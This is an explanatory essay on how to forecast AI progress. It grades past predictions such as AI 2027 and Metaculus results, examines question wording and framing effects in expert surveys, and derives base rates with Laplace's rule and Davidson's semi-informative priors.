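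*AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes a scenario in which AI begins to automate its own development and soon far exceeds human abilities. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a range of 70% to 90%. The scenario was therefore somewhat too fast overall, though it was too slow on revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

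Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, but the technology writer Ramez Naam thinks it was wildly wrong about what matters most. Both discuss the "time horizon", the length of task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person. Most of Todd's fellow forecasters expected AI systems to reach a horizon of three hours at 80% success by the end of 2026 on tests by the research organisation METR, and the systems reached it in April. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* instead uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own researchers' work, where the horizon at the same success rate was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He calculates that extrapolations from benchmarks overstate the OpenAI figure by a factor of 33, and that the original *AI 2027* scenario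 overstates it by a factor of more than 100.

Naam's comparison depends on his own adjustments to OpenAI's data, and the tasks in the two companies may differ. But correcting a few details would hardly close a gap this large. METR uses well-defined tasks that a computer can grade, and much of a researcher's work isn't like that. So Todd's forecasters could have underestimated progress on the tests while the scenario greatly overestimated how fast work inside the companies would change.

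Forecasts on AI questions that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019 showed the same split. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored the 69 questions that had resolved clearly. The site's combined forecasts underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Across all the questions, they showed no bias because the errors cancelled, as forecaster C's would have in the earlier example. Prieto doubts that some of the measures are informative about AI, such as the total power of the world's leading supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations.

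In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right, but asks where the economic growth and the job losses are. Revenue is some evidence against his view, because customers bought far more AI than almost anyone expected. But companies can buy a great deal of a technology before it changes the economy much, and Todd agrees that AI has had no large effects on GDP or employment so far, as he himself had predicted.

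### Older forecasts and the people who graded them

Most of the AI forecasts above were for one to three years ahead. For longer periods, researchers in several studies have collected old predictions and judged how many came true.

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technologies they thought likely by then. Albright (2002) found that about 80% of their forecasts about computers and communication had come true, but less than about 50% in every other field. Albright attributes this to computing already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, which gave Kahn and Wiener a trend to extend.

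Fye et al. (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. The forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. Technologies that never arrived have no arrival date to compare with the forecast, so this result leaves out the worst cases of hype.

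Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, looked at forecasts from the 1990s about 2020 and called their accuracy "respectably high". They also warn that such studies are hard to compare because each group of researchers assesses forecasts in its own way.

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* concludes that all the systematic studies it found, including those by Albright, Fye and Kott, have serious limitations. Open Philanthropy then paid for a new study, Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), which set out to check at least 400 long-term forecasts and test whether method, subject or time frame affected accuracy. But Open Philanthropy also found these results difficult to learn from, partly for the same reasons.

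A hit rate means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. A forecaster can reach 80% by predicting things that were nearly bound to happen. Most old forecasts also come without probabilities, so we can't check whether the forecasters were too confident. Kahn and Wiener were perfectly calibrated if they privately gave each of their computing predictions an 80% chance, but overconfident if they were certain of all of them.

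Grading is the other problem, because a vague prediction can pass or fail depending on who reads it. Amodei's forecast is only eighteen months old and is already hard to grade. *2025 in AI predictions* marks it as false and adds that the share of lines written by AI would not be a relevant measure anyway, but someone who counted lines at a company that used AI heavily could have reached a different verdict. The grade for *AI 2027* depends on the method of averaging as well as on judgement. Lifland and Kokotajlo get a pace of 58% to 66% when they average over categories of prediction, but a mean of 75% and a median of 84% over the individual predictions. To their credit, they report both sets of figures and explain why they prefer the lower ones.

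### Famous mistakes and selection

Many people form their view of technology forecasting from lists of famous errors. One large list, the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), records that Herbert Simon, the psychologist who explained intuition as recognition, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years.

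These errors by eminent people are good evidence that eminence does not prevent hype. But the archive sorts predictions into "falsified" and "open", with no category for those that came true, so it cannot show whether 10% or 90% of the field's forecasts failed. A list of things experts said AI would never do, with the dates when it did them, has the same defect.

AI Forecast Ledger records successes as well as failures, but it selects "the loudest public predictions". Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only the forecast that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. Predictions usually attract attention because they are bold, and bold predictions are more likely to fail, so this one-in-five success rate shouldn't lower anyone's opinion of ordinary forecasts.

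Successful forecasts also deserve suspicion, because when enough people make public predictions, somebody will be right about almost anything. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics, a forecast that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". Marcus did better with his prediction that no single system would solve more than four of a set of difficult tasks by the end of 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* marks as correct.

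The scoring date can also bias the results. Suppose someone in 2025 forecasts that AI will reach some level in 2030. If AI gets there in 2026, the error is clear four years before the forecast date. If AI gets there only in 2035, nobody can call the forecast wrong until after 2030. When a value can only rise, early scoring therefore catches forecasts that were too slow but can miss those that were too fast. This affects part of Todd's review. He can already count every end-of-2026 forecast that AI has beaten, but his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies, which he admits may be too high, was still open. The bias runs the other way for short-term promises such as Amodei's, which count as wrong once their deadline passes, even if they come true a year later.

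A fair record of forecasts starts with a list fixed before the answers are known and scores every item when it falls due. The tournament and the panel do this, so they deserve more weight than any collection of quotations, even though they cover only a few years.

### Why misses come together

If the four AI results in the tournament are treated as independent, they suggest that the superforecasters were too cautious. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the four results gives about 1 in 32,000, and multiplying the experts' gives about 1 in 500, so the results would favour the experts' numbers by about 65 to 1.

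But multiplying the ratios is only valid if the results are independent, and these clearly weren't. Language models improved faster than most people expected, which raised the scores in mathematics, exams and reading together. A superforecaster who had foreseen this would have raised all four probabilities. If we count the four results as one surprise and use the typical ratio for a single question, they favour the experts by a little under 3 to 1.

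Suppose someone gives equal weight to a slow view of AI, under which the 2040 event has a 10% probability, and a fast view, under which it has a 40% probability. Their overall estimate is 25%. Evidence that favours the fast view by 3 to 1 would raise it to 32.5%, and evidence that favours it by 65 to 1 would raise it to almost 40%. Even 3 to 1 may be too high, because the tournament found no link between accuracy on the short-run questions and beliefs about long-run risk.

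A hundred old predictions from one book may provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent ones, because many can depend on the same trend. Kahn and Wiener's computing predictions did well as a group because many of them depended on electronics getting cheaper and better. If that trend had stopped in 1970, most of them would have failed together, and Albright would have concluded that computing was unusually hard to forecast.

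So there is less evidence than the number of resolved questions suggests, and less still for human-level AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's main weaknesses. People sometimes call a forecast wrong before it has resolved. For example, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model of the computing power that human-level AI might need pointed to the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls this about twenty years too late, but it is comparing the model with more recent forecasts, since human-level AI has not yet arrived.

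### What correction the record supports

Past results give no good reason to raise or lower every technology forecast. The tournament's participants were too slow on AI and too fast on green hydrogen, and the pooled Metaculus forecasts had no bias. The essay *Futurism's Track Record* suggests that futurists have usually been right about what is feasible and too optimistic about when. This fits Simon's and Minsky's predictions well, but it is the writer's impression from reading old predictions, not the result of a systematic survey.

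The record supports forecasting faster progress on AI benchmarks over the next year or two, at least for people whose past forecasts were too slow. Those whose forecasts were already close, as the 2025 survey respondents' were on most of the tests, have less to correct. Other people's forecasts may also have been corrected already. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that its panel raised its expectations of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, so adjusting the newer forecasts for the old mistakes may correct the same error twice.

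Promises by company leaders need a correction in the other direction. Todd suggests that what they expect in six months will take six to eighteen months. This rule is reasonable for a product or a coding milestone, but it comes from a few recent cases, and we can't assume that the same proportion applies to a fourteen-year forecast.

Benchmarks are a poor guide to the question about US firms, which depends on what businesses do and what they tell the Census Bureau. The closest measure in Todd's review is the share of work tasks done with the help of AI. Most forecasters expected 4% by the end of 2025 and the outcome was 5.7%, so they underestimated the rise, but by much less than they did on mathematics. This one miss is a reason to take faster adoption seriously and perhaps to add a few percentage points to a cautious estimate.

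The record of past forecasts gives more reason to be unsure about 2040 than to raise or lower the estimate. The faster progress on tests is evidence for a higher probability, but the short time horizons inside OpenAI and Google are evidence for a lower one, since the question is about outperforming professionals at their actual work. Anyone whose estimate was 2% or 98% should probably move towards the middle, because forecasters with good track records recently gave a 2% chance to something that happened three years later.

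## Writing the question so that it can be judged true or false

The wording of old forecasts, such as Dario Amodei's about AI writing 90% of code, causes many of the arguments over them. A forecaster can prevent most of these arguments by specifying in writing the event, the threshold it must reach, the date and the source that will be used to judge the outcome. Forecasters call these specifications the resolution criteria.

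"AI will change everything" specifies none of these. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question in 2025, in the first survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Panelists estimated how AI's effect on society by the end of 2040 would compare with that of past technologies, on a scale that ran from a leading brand of windscreen wipers, through electricity and agriculture, to the rise of humans. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute decided from the start not to score the answers, because the question is inherently subjective, and offered prizes for thoughtful explanations instead. The answers reveal some of how experts see AI, but no outcome could prove any of them wrong.

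The same panel's question about driverless taxis is much better for scoring forecasts. Panelists forecast the percentage of US ride-hailing trips that will be in cars that drive themselves, without a human ready to take over. The institute will decide the answer from the financial reports of the larger ride-hailing companies, using data up to 1 January 2031. If it can't find credible reports, it will consult at least three experts from outside the panel. A forecaster can turn this into a yes-or-no question by adding a threshold, such as 20%, the median expert's forecast for 2030.

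The institute also gave panelists a starting figure of 0.27% for the end of 2024 and showed how it had calculated it. Forecasters build on such figures, so mistakes in them matter. For a question about the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI, panelists saw a starting value of 2%, but a later version of the same research put it at about 4%. In a question about jobs, the institute accidentally printed the white-collar total in the blue-collar table, so anyone who compared the two years' totals would have seen growth of 11%, although the text below correctly gave 2.67%. The starting figure is worth checking and writing down next to the question, with its date.

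### Four meanings of a technology shift

People who say that a technology "will arrive" by 2030 may mean that it will work in a demonstration, that it will be affordable and on sale, that most potential users will have it, or that it will have measurably changed society. Each meaning needs its own question, as driverless taxis show.

| Meaning | Possible question, with a date added | Deciding source |
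|---|---|---|
| It works in a demonstration | Will a car drive itself across a large US city with nobody at the wheel? | A test with independent observers |
| It is affordable and on sale | Will the public be able to buy driverless rides in ten US cities for no more than the usual taxi fare? | Published fares |
| Most potential users have it | Will driverless cars provide at least half of US ride-hailing trips? | Company reports |
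| Society has measurably changed | Will the number of people working as taxi drivers fall by half? | Official employment statistics |

In April 2025 the driverless-taxi company Waymo was selling more than 250,000 rides a week, but that was only about a quarter of one percent of US ride-hailing trips. It would have been correct to say either that driverless taxis had arrived or that they had hardly begun.

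A technology has to work before anyone can sell it, and it has to be available before most people can have it. So for a fixed date, a person's probabilities should not rise from the first meaning to the third. The fourth meaning has no fixed place in this order, because a technology such as a weapon may change society while few people use it, and most people may adopt a technology without any visible effect on the economy.

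Inferring AI's effects from its abilities is especially uncertain. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists and other groups to forecast the US economy, first overall and then on the assumption that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even on that assumption, the economists expected annual GDP growth of only 3.5% by 2050, and expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55%. Experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different views of how very capable AI would affect it, and less because they disagreed about how soon such AI would exist. Two people can therefore agree on the probability that AI will outperform professionals and still disagree about whether it will "change everything".

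### The two examples in full

The first running example is about use, the third meaning:

> Will the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey report that at least 50% of US firms used AI, for any survey period that ends on or before 31 December 2030?

The survey asks firms whether they used AI in any of their business functions during the previous two weeks. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. A furniture maker that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one, so we can't compare figures from before and after the change. Under the broader wording, 18% of firms answered yes in November 2025 and 22% at the end of July 2026. The example uses no later data, so that everyone who works through it starts from the same two numbers.

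A few details still need rules. An estimate of 49.6% counts as a no, even if newspapers round it to half. A survey period that ends in December 2030 counts even if the Bureau publishes the result in January. Later revisions don't change the verdict. If the Bureau again broadens or narrows the set of uses it asks about before the share reaches 50%, the forecast is void, because the new wording could push the share past 50% without any firm changing what it does.

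The forecast is also about what firms report, which may differ from what they do. An owner who doesn't know that the staff use a chatbot will answer no, and a firm where one person tried it once that fortnight may answer yes.

The second example is closest to the second meaning, because it requires a product on sale at a limited cost:

> Will an AI system that meets LEAP's definition of artificial general intelligence exist by 31 December 2040?

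Under the definition that the Forecasting Research Institute gave the panel in spring 2026, the system must be commercially available and cost at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. In every primarily non-physical occupation, it must be able to do at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks better than a professional who outperforms nine in ten of their colleagues. The standard is human performance in 2025, so it does not rise if professionals improve with new tools.

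The word "every" makes this definition demanding. A system that met the standard in law, accounting and programming but could do only 85% of an air traffic controller's tasks would fail. METR has used the same term, AGI, for AI that can take over the great bulk of non-physical work and do it as well as experts, even on complex projects that take months. That definition allows for a few occupations AI can't do, and it sets no explicit limit on cost. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's own post paraphrases its definition as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which sets a higher human standard but covers less of the work. A person who gives 30% to one of these definitions may reasonably give a different number to another.

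No official statistic will settle the 2040 question, so people will have to judge it. The institute asked its panelists in what year more than half of them would agree that such a system exists, and the median expert's answer, assuming it happens before 2100, was 2050. The 2040 question uses the same majority rule but fixes the date. In January 2041, the panelists would vote on whether a qualifying system existed by the deadline. If LEAP has ended by then, another panel with a similar mix of expertise would vote.

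### How wording moved the researchers' dates

Sarma and colleagues list framing effects, where the phrasing of a question changes people's answers, among the limitations of expert surveys. The best-known case in AI comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in 2025, for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. They asked some of the researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast was a 50% probability by 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the 50% date was 2116.

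This looks incoherent, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The second event should therefore be at least as likely as the first by any date, and its 50% date should be 2047 or earlier. Instead it is 69 years later, and the 2016 and 2022 surveys also showed gaps of more than 60 years.

Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because in both questions Grace and colleagues told people to think about what was feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. They also told people to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Different researchers answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't prove that any one researcher held incoherent beliefs. But Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the two large groups should have had similar views.

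One better justification for the gap is that only the researchers who considered tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those who considered occupations could allow for a war or another disaster that halts research. This would justify a later date, but it could explain most of a 69-year gap only if they thought such a disaster very likely.

The researchers who considered occupations had just estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be replaced. This may have drawn their attention to the hardest cases, which are easy to overlook when thinking about "every task". People may also picture a task as something short and well defined, but think an occupation includes deciding what to do and fitting the pieces together. Grace and colleagues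 say they don't know what caused the gap, and the survey can't separate the causes because the two sets of questions differed in several ways at once.

Asking the researchers for years rather than probabilities produced a second framing effect. Half of them received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the number of years until each would apply. The other half received three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave a probability for each. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers. For machines that do every task better than humans, the 50% point was 17 years away among those who gave years and 34 years away among those who gave probabilities.

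Counting from 2023, those are 2040 and 2057. The answers from one half of the researchers put the probability for 2040 at 50%, while those from the other half put it below 50%. The published date of 2047 combines the two sets of answers. The 17-year difference is larger than the change that attracted attention at the time, when the combined date moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later.

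AI Impacts, which runs these surveys, explains in its *FAQ* that it tests its questions on people who think aloud as they answer, and that it keeps asking several versions because earlier rounds showed that the answers depend on the wording. In 2023, however, every version of its question about human extinction or a similar disaster produced a median of 5% or 10%, whether or not the question set a hundred-year deadline. AI Impacts takes this as a sign that the result is robust, but it could also mean that many people chose a small round number and paid little attention to the deadline.

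AI Impacts released the results of a newer survey round in September 2026. Its questions stay almost the same from round to round, so readers can track how opinion has moved if they compare answers to the same version of a question.

A person can run a small version of this test on their own estimate. For the 2040 question, they could write down a probability, then on another day write down the year by which they think the event is 50% likely. If they said 25% for 2040 but name 2038 as the year, the answers contradict each other. They could also list the occupations that seem hardest for AI and see whether the list changes their estimate.

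### The disputes over LEAP's first report

LEAP's first survey described three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes. In the moderate one, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days, and robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid one, no freelance software engineer can outperform AI, and AI can also write a novel good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Panelists had to divide 100% among the three.

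Critics objected that there was no option for less progress than the slow scenario. Someone who expected AI to stall had to assign their probability to a scenario that includes household robots. Calling so much progress "slow" may also have made the moderate scenario seem like the natural middle. The first version of the report added to the confusion by saying that progress in the slow scenario would "plateau at close-to-current levels".

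The institute's researchers replied that the question asks which scenario matches best, so "slow" also covers anything slower. They added that longer lists of scenarios make surveys more tiring and the answers worse, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. These are fair points, but we still can't infer how likely experts thought a real stall was from the 28% that the average expert gave to the slow scenario. A fourth option, "less progress than any of these", would have let experts give a stall its own probability and added only one line to the question.

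The other dispute was about what the percentages meant. The institute had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. This was a predicted share of votes, not a probability, but the report presented it as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 20% likely. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 10% of the panel to choose "rapid" anyway. The share she should expect on average is

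$$0.2 \times 90\% + 0.8 \times 10\% = 26\%$$

She should answer 26% if the institute scores answers by squared error. If it scores them by absolute distance from the result, she should answer 10%, the more likely of the two outcomes. Another expert might be certain that progress will be ambiguous and that 26% of the panel will call it rapid. He would also answer 26%, although he sees no chance of a clear case of rapid progress.

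Few people are likely to work this out in the middle of a long survey. Some probably gave their own probability of rapid progress, and at least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread the question. Nobody can tell which question each person answered, so the 23% is hard to interpret even when it is labelled correctly.

The institute had a reason for asking about votes. Someone would have to judge whether progress had been "rapid", whereas a vote in 2030 will produce a number that the institute can use to score the predictions. Predictions about other people can also help identify accurate forecasters, since Helmer (2024) reports a strong connection between how accurately people predict others' forecasts and how accurate their own forecasts are. But the institute could also have asked for each expert's own probability, which was the number most readers wanted.

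After the criticism, the institute corrected its report and announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. It agreed that the results needed the words "best matching", but defended the three scenarios. Karger and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the LEAP report, used the same scenarios in a later survey but asked respondents for their own probabilities. This avoided the confusion between votes and probabilities, though respondents still had only three scenarios to choose from. The average economist gave moderate and rapid progress a combined probability of 61.4%.

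The 2040 example also relies on a panel, but it asks for the probability that a majority will say yes. This can differ from the probability that the AI exists. Suppose a person gives the AI a 25% chance of existing, and thinks the panel would miss it 10% of the time if it existed and wrongly announce it 5% of the time if it didn't. Their probability of a yes vote is then about 26%, so the panel's mistakes hardly change the estimate. For someone who gives the AI only a 1% chance, the same error rates raise the probability of a yes vote to almost 6%, mostly because the panel might announce an AI that doesn't exist.

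## Finding a starting number from base rates

Someone who has written a clear question next needs a starting number. They can get one by setting aside the details of the question, finding similar past cases and calculating the share in which the outcome occurred. That share is the base rate, and those cases are the reference class.

### The outside view

Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this approach the outside view. The inside view starts from the details of the case, such as the plan and the remaining steps. The LessWrong forum article *Inside/outside view* gives the example of someone who expects to do 20% of a project each day and so finish in five days. If they finished all their earlier projects just before the deadline, and this one is due in 30 days, the outside-view forecast is 30 days.

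Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect past statistics. These decision makers make overly optimistic forecasts because they anchor them on plans and scenarios. Someone who forecasts a technology by imagining each breakthrough that would lead to it can make the same mistake, because they leave out unforeseen delays.

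In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman recommends starting with the base rate and then adjusting it. To guess a woman's height, you would start with the average for women in her city, and guess higher if you learned that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team. A colleague of Kahneman's once compared their team with similar ones and made a grim forecast that proved very accurate. Kahneman calls that accuracy a fluke and claims only that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies, and sometimes shows that the inside view is far off.

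Planners call this method reference class forecasting. According to *From Nobel Prize to project management*, the American Planning Association recommended it in 2005 for non-routine projects, alongside traditional methods. A planner can look up many finished bridges or railways, but technology shifts are rarer and less alike.

### How fast firms adopted earlier technologies

For at least half of US firms to report using AI by the end of 2030, the share has to rise from 22% to 50% in four years and five months. Earlier office technologies are a natural reference class. The Australian Bureau of Statistics surveyed businesses with employees about several of them while businesses were still adopting them. The figures come from its *Business Use of Information Technology, 1997-98* (1999), *Business Use of Information Technology, 1999-2000* (2000) and *Year Book Australia, 2003* (2003).

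| Share of Australian businesses with | June 1994 | June 1997 | June 1998 | June 2000 | June 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 49% | – | 63% | 76% | 84% |
| Internet access | – | 16% | 29% | 56% | 69% |
| A web site | – | – | 6% | 16% | 22% |

If the shares grew evenly between surveys, internet access rose from 22% around December 1997 to 50% around January 2000. That took about two years, less than half the time AI has for the same increase.

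Computers probably spread much more slowly. They had almost reached 50% by 1994, and gained only 3.5 percentage points a year from then until 1998. At that pace, going from 22% to 50% would take eight years. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs.

Web sites had reached 22% in June 2001, the same level as AI in July 2026. They had gained six points in the previous year, and at that pace they would have needed another four years and eight months to reach 50%, which is slightly too long.

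One technology in three would therefore have met the deadline, which gives a starting probability of about 33%. This number is rough because two of the three results depend on an assumed pace. Cloud services also belong in the class, since firms rent them by subscription much as they do AI, and a forecaster with good figures for them should add them.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The 1998 figure includes any firm with internet access, while the US survey counts only firms that used AI in the previous two weeks. These surveys also give the smallest firms as much weight as the largest, and the smallest adopt later. The bureau's *Business Use of Information Technology, Preliminary, 1997-98* found that 90% of businesses with at least 100 staff had internet access, but only 26% of those with one to four.

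Survivorship bias is probably a bigger problem. Computers and the internet come to mind because nearly every firm ended up with them, while few people remember an office technology that stalled at 20% of firms. Including the stalled technologies would make the list fairer and lower the base rate. However, Astral Codex Ten notes that AI has so far spread faster than the personal computer in nearly every way, so the internet may be a better comparison.

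### Laplace's rule for events that have never happened

No AI has met the definition in the 2040 question, so the observed frequency is zero. That doesn't justify a probability of zero, just as seeing the sun rise three times doesn't justify certainty that it will rise a fourth. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for such cases. Davidson (2021) applied it to AI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy.

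Treat each year as a trial in which the event has the same unknown chance p, and treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. For a given p, the chance of n years without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging over all the values of p gives

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

By the same calculation, the chance of n + m years without the event is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that m more years pass without it, once n years already have. The chance that it happens within those m years is what remains:

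$$1 - \frac{n+1}{n+m+1} = \frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

By the usual account, AI research began at Dartmouth College in 1956. That makes n = 70 in 2026, and m = 14 for the years to the end of 2040, so the probability is 14/85, or about 16%. If we count instead from 2012, around when deep learning, the method behind today's systems, began to overtake older methods, n is only 14 and the probability is 14/29, or about 48%. Under Laplace's rule, an event that hasn't happened in n years has about a 50% chance of happening in the next n years.

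The threefold gap comes entirely from deciding which years count as attempts. Someone who starts in 1956 treats all AI research as one effort at the same task, so seven decades of failure suggest that the task is hard. Someone who starts in 2012 thinks the earlier methods could never have worked, so we can't learn anything from their failure about how hard the task is. This is the reference class problem, which also affected the earlier estimate of Angelina Jolie's cancer risk. More counting won't solve it, because the right start date depends on how AI works, which the outside view was supposed to let the forecaster ignore.

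Both numbers are also flawed because Laplace's rule, before any trials have taken place, gives the event a 50% chance of happening in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Anyone who had applied it in 2012 would have been 93% sure that AI would outperform professionals in every non-physical occupation by 2026.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson wanted to remove this early optimism. He asked what someone should believe in 2021 if they had been isolated since 1956 and had learned each year only how much effort was going into AI and whether AGI existed yet. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. A prior is an estimate made before looking at the more detailed evidence. Davidson called his "semi-informative" because it uses common sense and reference classes but ignores how AI systems are built.

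He replaced the 50% chance of success in the first year with a much lower chance, 1/N. He also considered how quickly each failure should lower the estimate, but the values he found reasonable made little difference. With the simplest of them, the chance of success within m years after n years of failure is

$$\frac{m}{N+n+m-1}$$

This is Laplace's rule when N is 2. To choose a better N, Davidson used four reference classes.

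| Reference class | What Davidson counted or assumed | Chance in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a cautious estimate, 1/50 on an optimistic one |
| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Ten attempts, with less than half a success expected in ten years | Below 1/100 |
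| Developments that transformed work and society | Two in all of history | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | The yearly rate at which mathematicians settle them | About 1/170 |

Davidson thought all four arguments were fairly weak. He considered the scientific fields the most relevant class and the conjectures the least, although the conjectures had the best data. He settled on a first-year chance of 1/300, with a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. At 1/300, the chance of success reaches 50% only after about 300 years of effort.

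For the 2040 question, a first-year chance of 1/300 gives a probability of 3.7% counting from 1956 and 4.3% counting from 2012. The start date now hardly matters, because a person who expected the work to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure. But the reference class problem remains, because the result still depends on the first-year chance chosen. Counting from 1956, 1/100 gives 7.7% and 1/1000 gives 1.3%.

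Davidson also doubted that calendar years were the best measure of effort. In one version of his model, each trial was a 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers had ever done. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for the US research workforce, so trials were happening unusually fast in AI. In another version, each trial was a 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system. Computing power was getting cheaper and companies were spending more on it, so this version had even more trials before 2036, the year he focused on.

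| Clock | AGI by 2036, low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate | High estimate, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

For his overall estimate, Davidson gave each clock an initial weight of 30%, put the other 10% on AGI being impossible, and adjusted the weights for the failures so far. He arrived at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other choices he found plausible gave between 1% and 18% by 2036.

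The computing used to train AI has since grown faster than in his conservative scenario, in which the largest training run would cost $100 million in 2036. His aggressive scenario put that figure at $100 billion. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reports that AI revenue was already high enough by 2023 to pay for training runs of more than $100 million. Faster growth means more chances of success before 2040, but also that more trials have already failed.

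Davidson said the model's main weakness is that it leaves out evidence of how close AI is to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made the near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. After five years of rapid progress, the same omission may well make them too low. He also admitted that a constant chance in every trial is unrealistic, but he tested models with several successive steps that gave similar results after a few decades.

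A reader commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the model, went further and called the prior "useless", arguing that there is no clear-cut first trial of building AGI, let alone one with a sensible probability. That is a fair complaint about the term "first trial", but Davidson's assumption can be restated without it, as a 50% chance of success within about 300 years. The harder problem is that nobody has much reason to choose 300 years over 100.

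Another reader, commenting on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, argued that the prior should give more weight to earlier dates. Far more people wonder when AGI will arrive in the years just before it does than long before, so someone who is asking probably lives shortly before its arrival. If the number of such people grows exponentially, half of them live within the last doubling period before AGI arrives. But this argument assumes that AGI will arrive, and it would have sounded equally convincing during any earlier AI boom.

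Davidson intended the prior as a starting point, and his estimate changed a lot once he used more evidence. Astral Codex Ten reports that in 2023 he published an updated version of Ajeya Cotra's model of computing power, with a median date of 2043.

These methods give starting numbers for the 2040 question from about 1% to 48%. The 16% from Laplace's rule is usable mainly because it lies well inside that range. A forecaster who starts with it should be willing to move far from it when considering evidence about AI itself.

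### Do base rates mislead about AI?

On most subjects, forecasters do well by starting from base rates. AI forecasting programs have almost caught up with skilled human forecasters, and Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) attributes much of this to their ability to base nearly every part of a forecast on explicit historical frequencies. But on AI, the best people and the best programs have both expected slower progress than occurred. According to Astral Codex Ten, in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result in September.

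In most fields, forecasters who start from a base rate and adjust it slightly do better than those who reason from a big idea. Some experts think the reverse is true of AI, where the big idea is scaling laws, the regular improvement of AI models as developers use more computing power and data. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* supports this view, arguing that people who anchor on past and present abilities underestimate how much future AI will do that current AI can't do at all. Even when they try to allow for this, they tend to imagine AI spreading gradually to tasks close to those it can already do.

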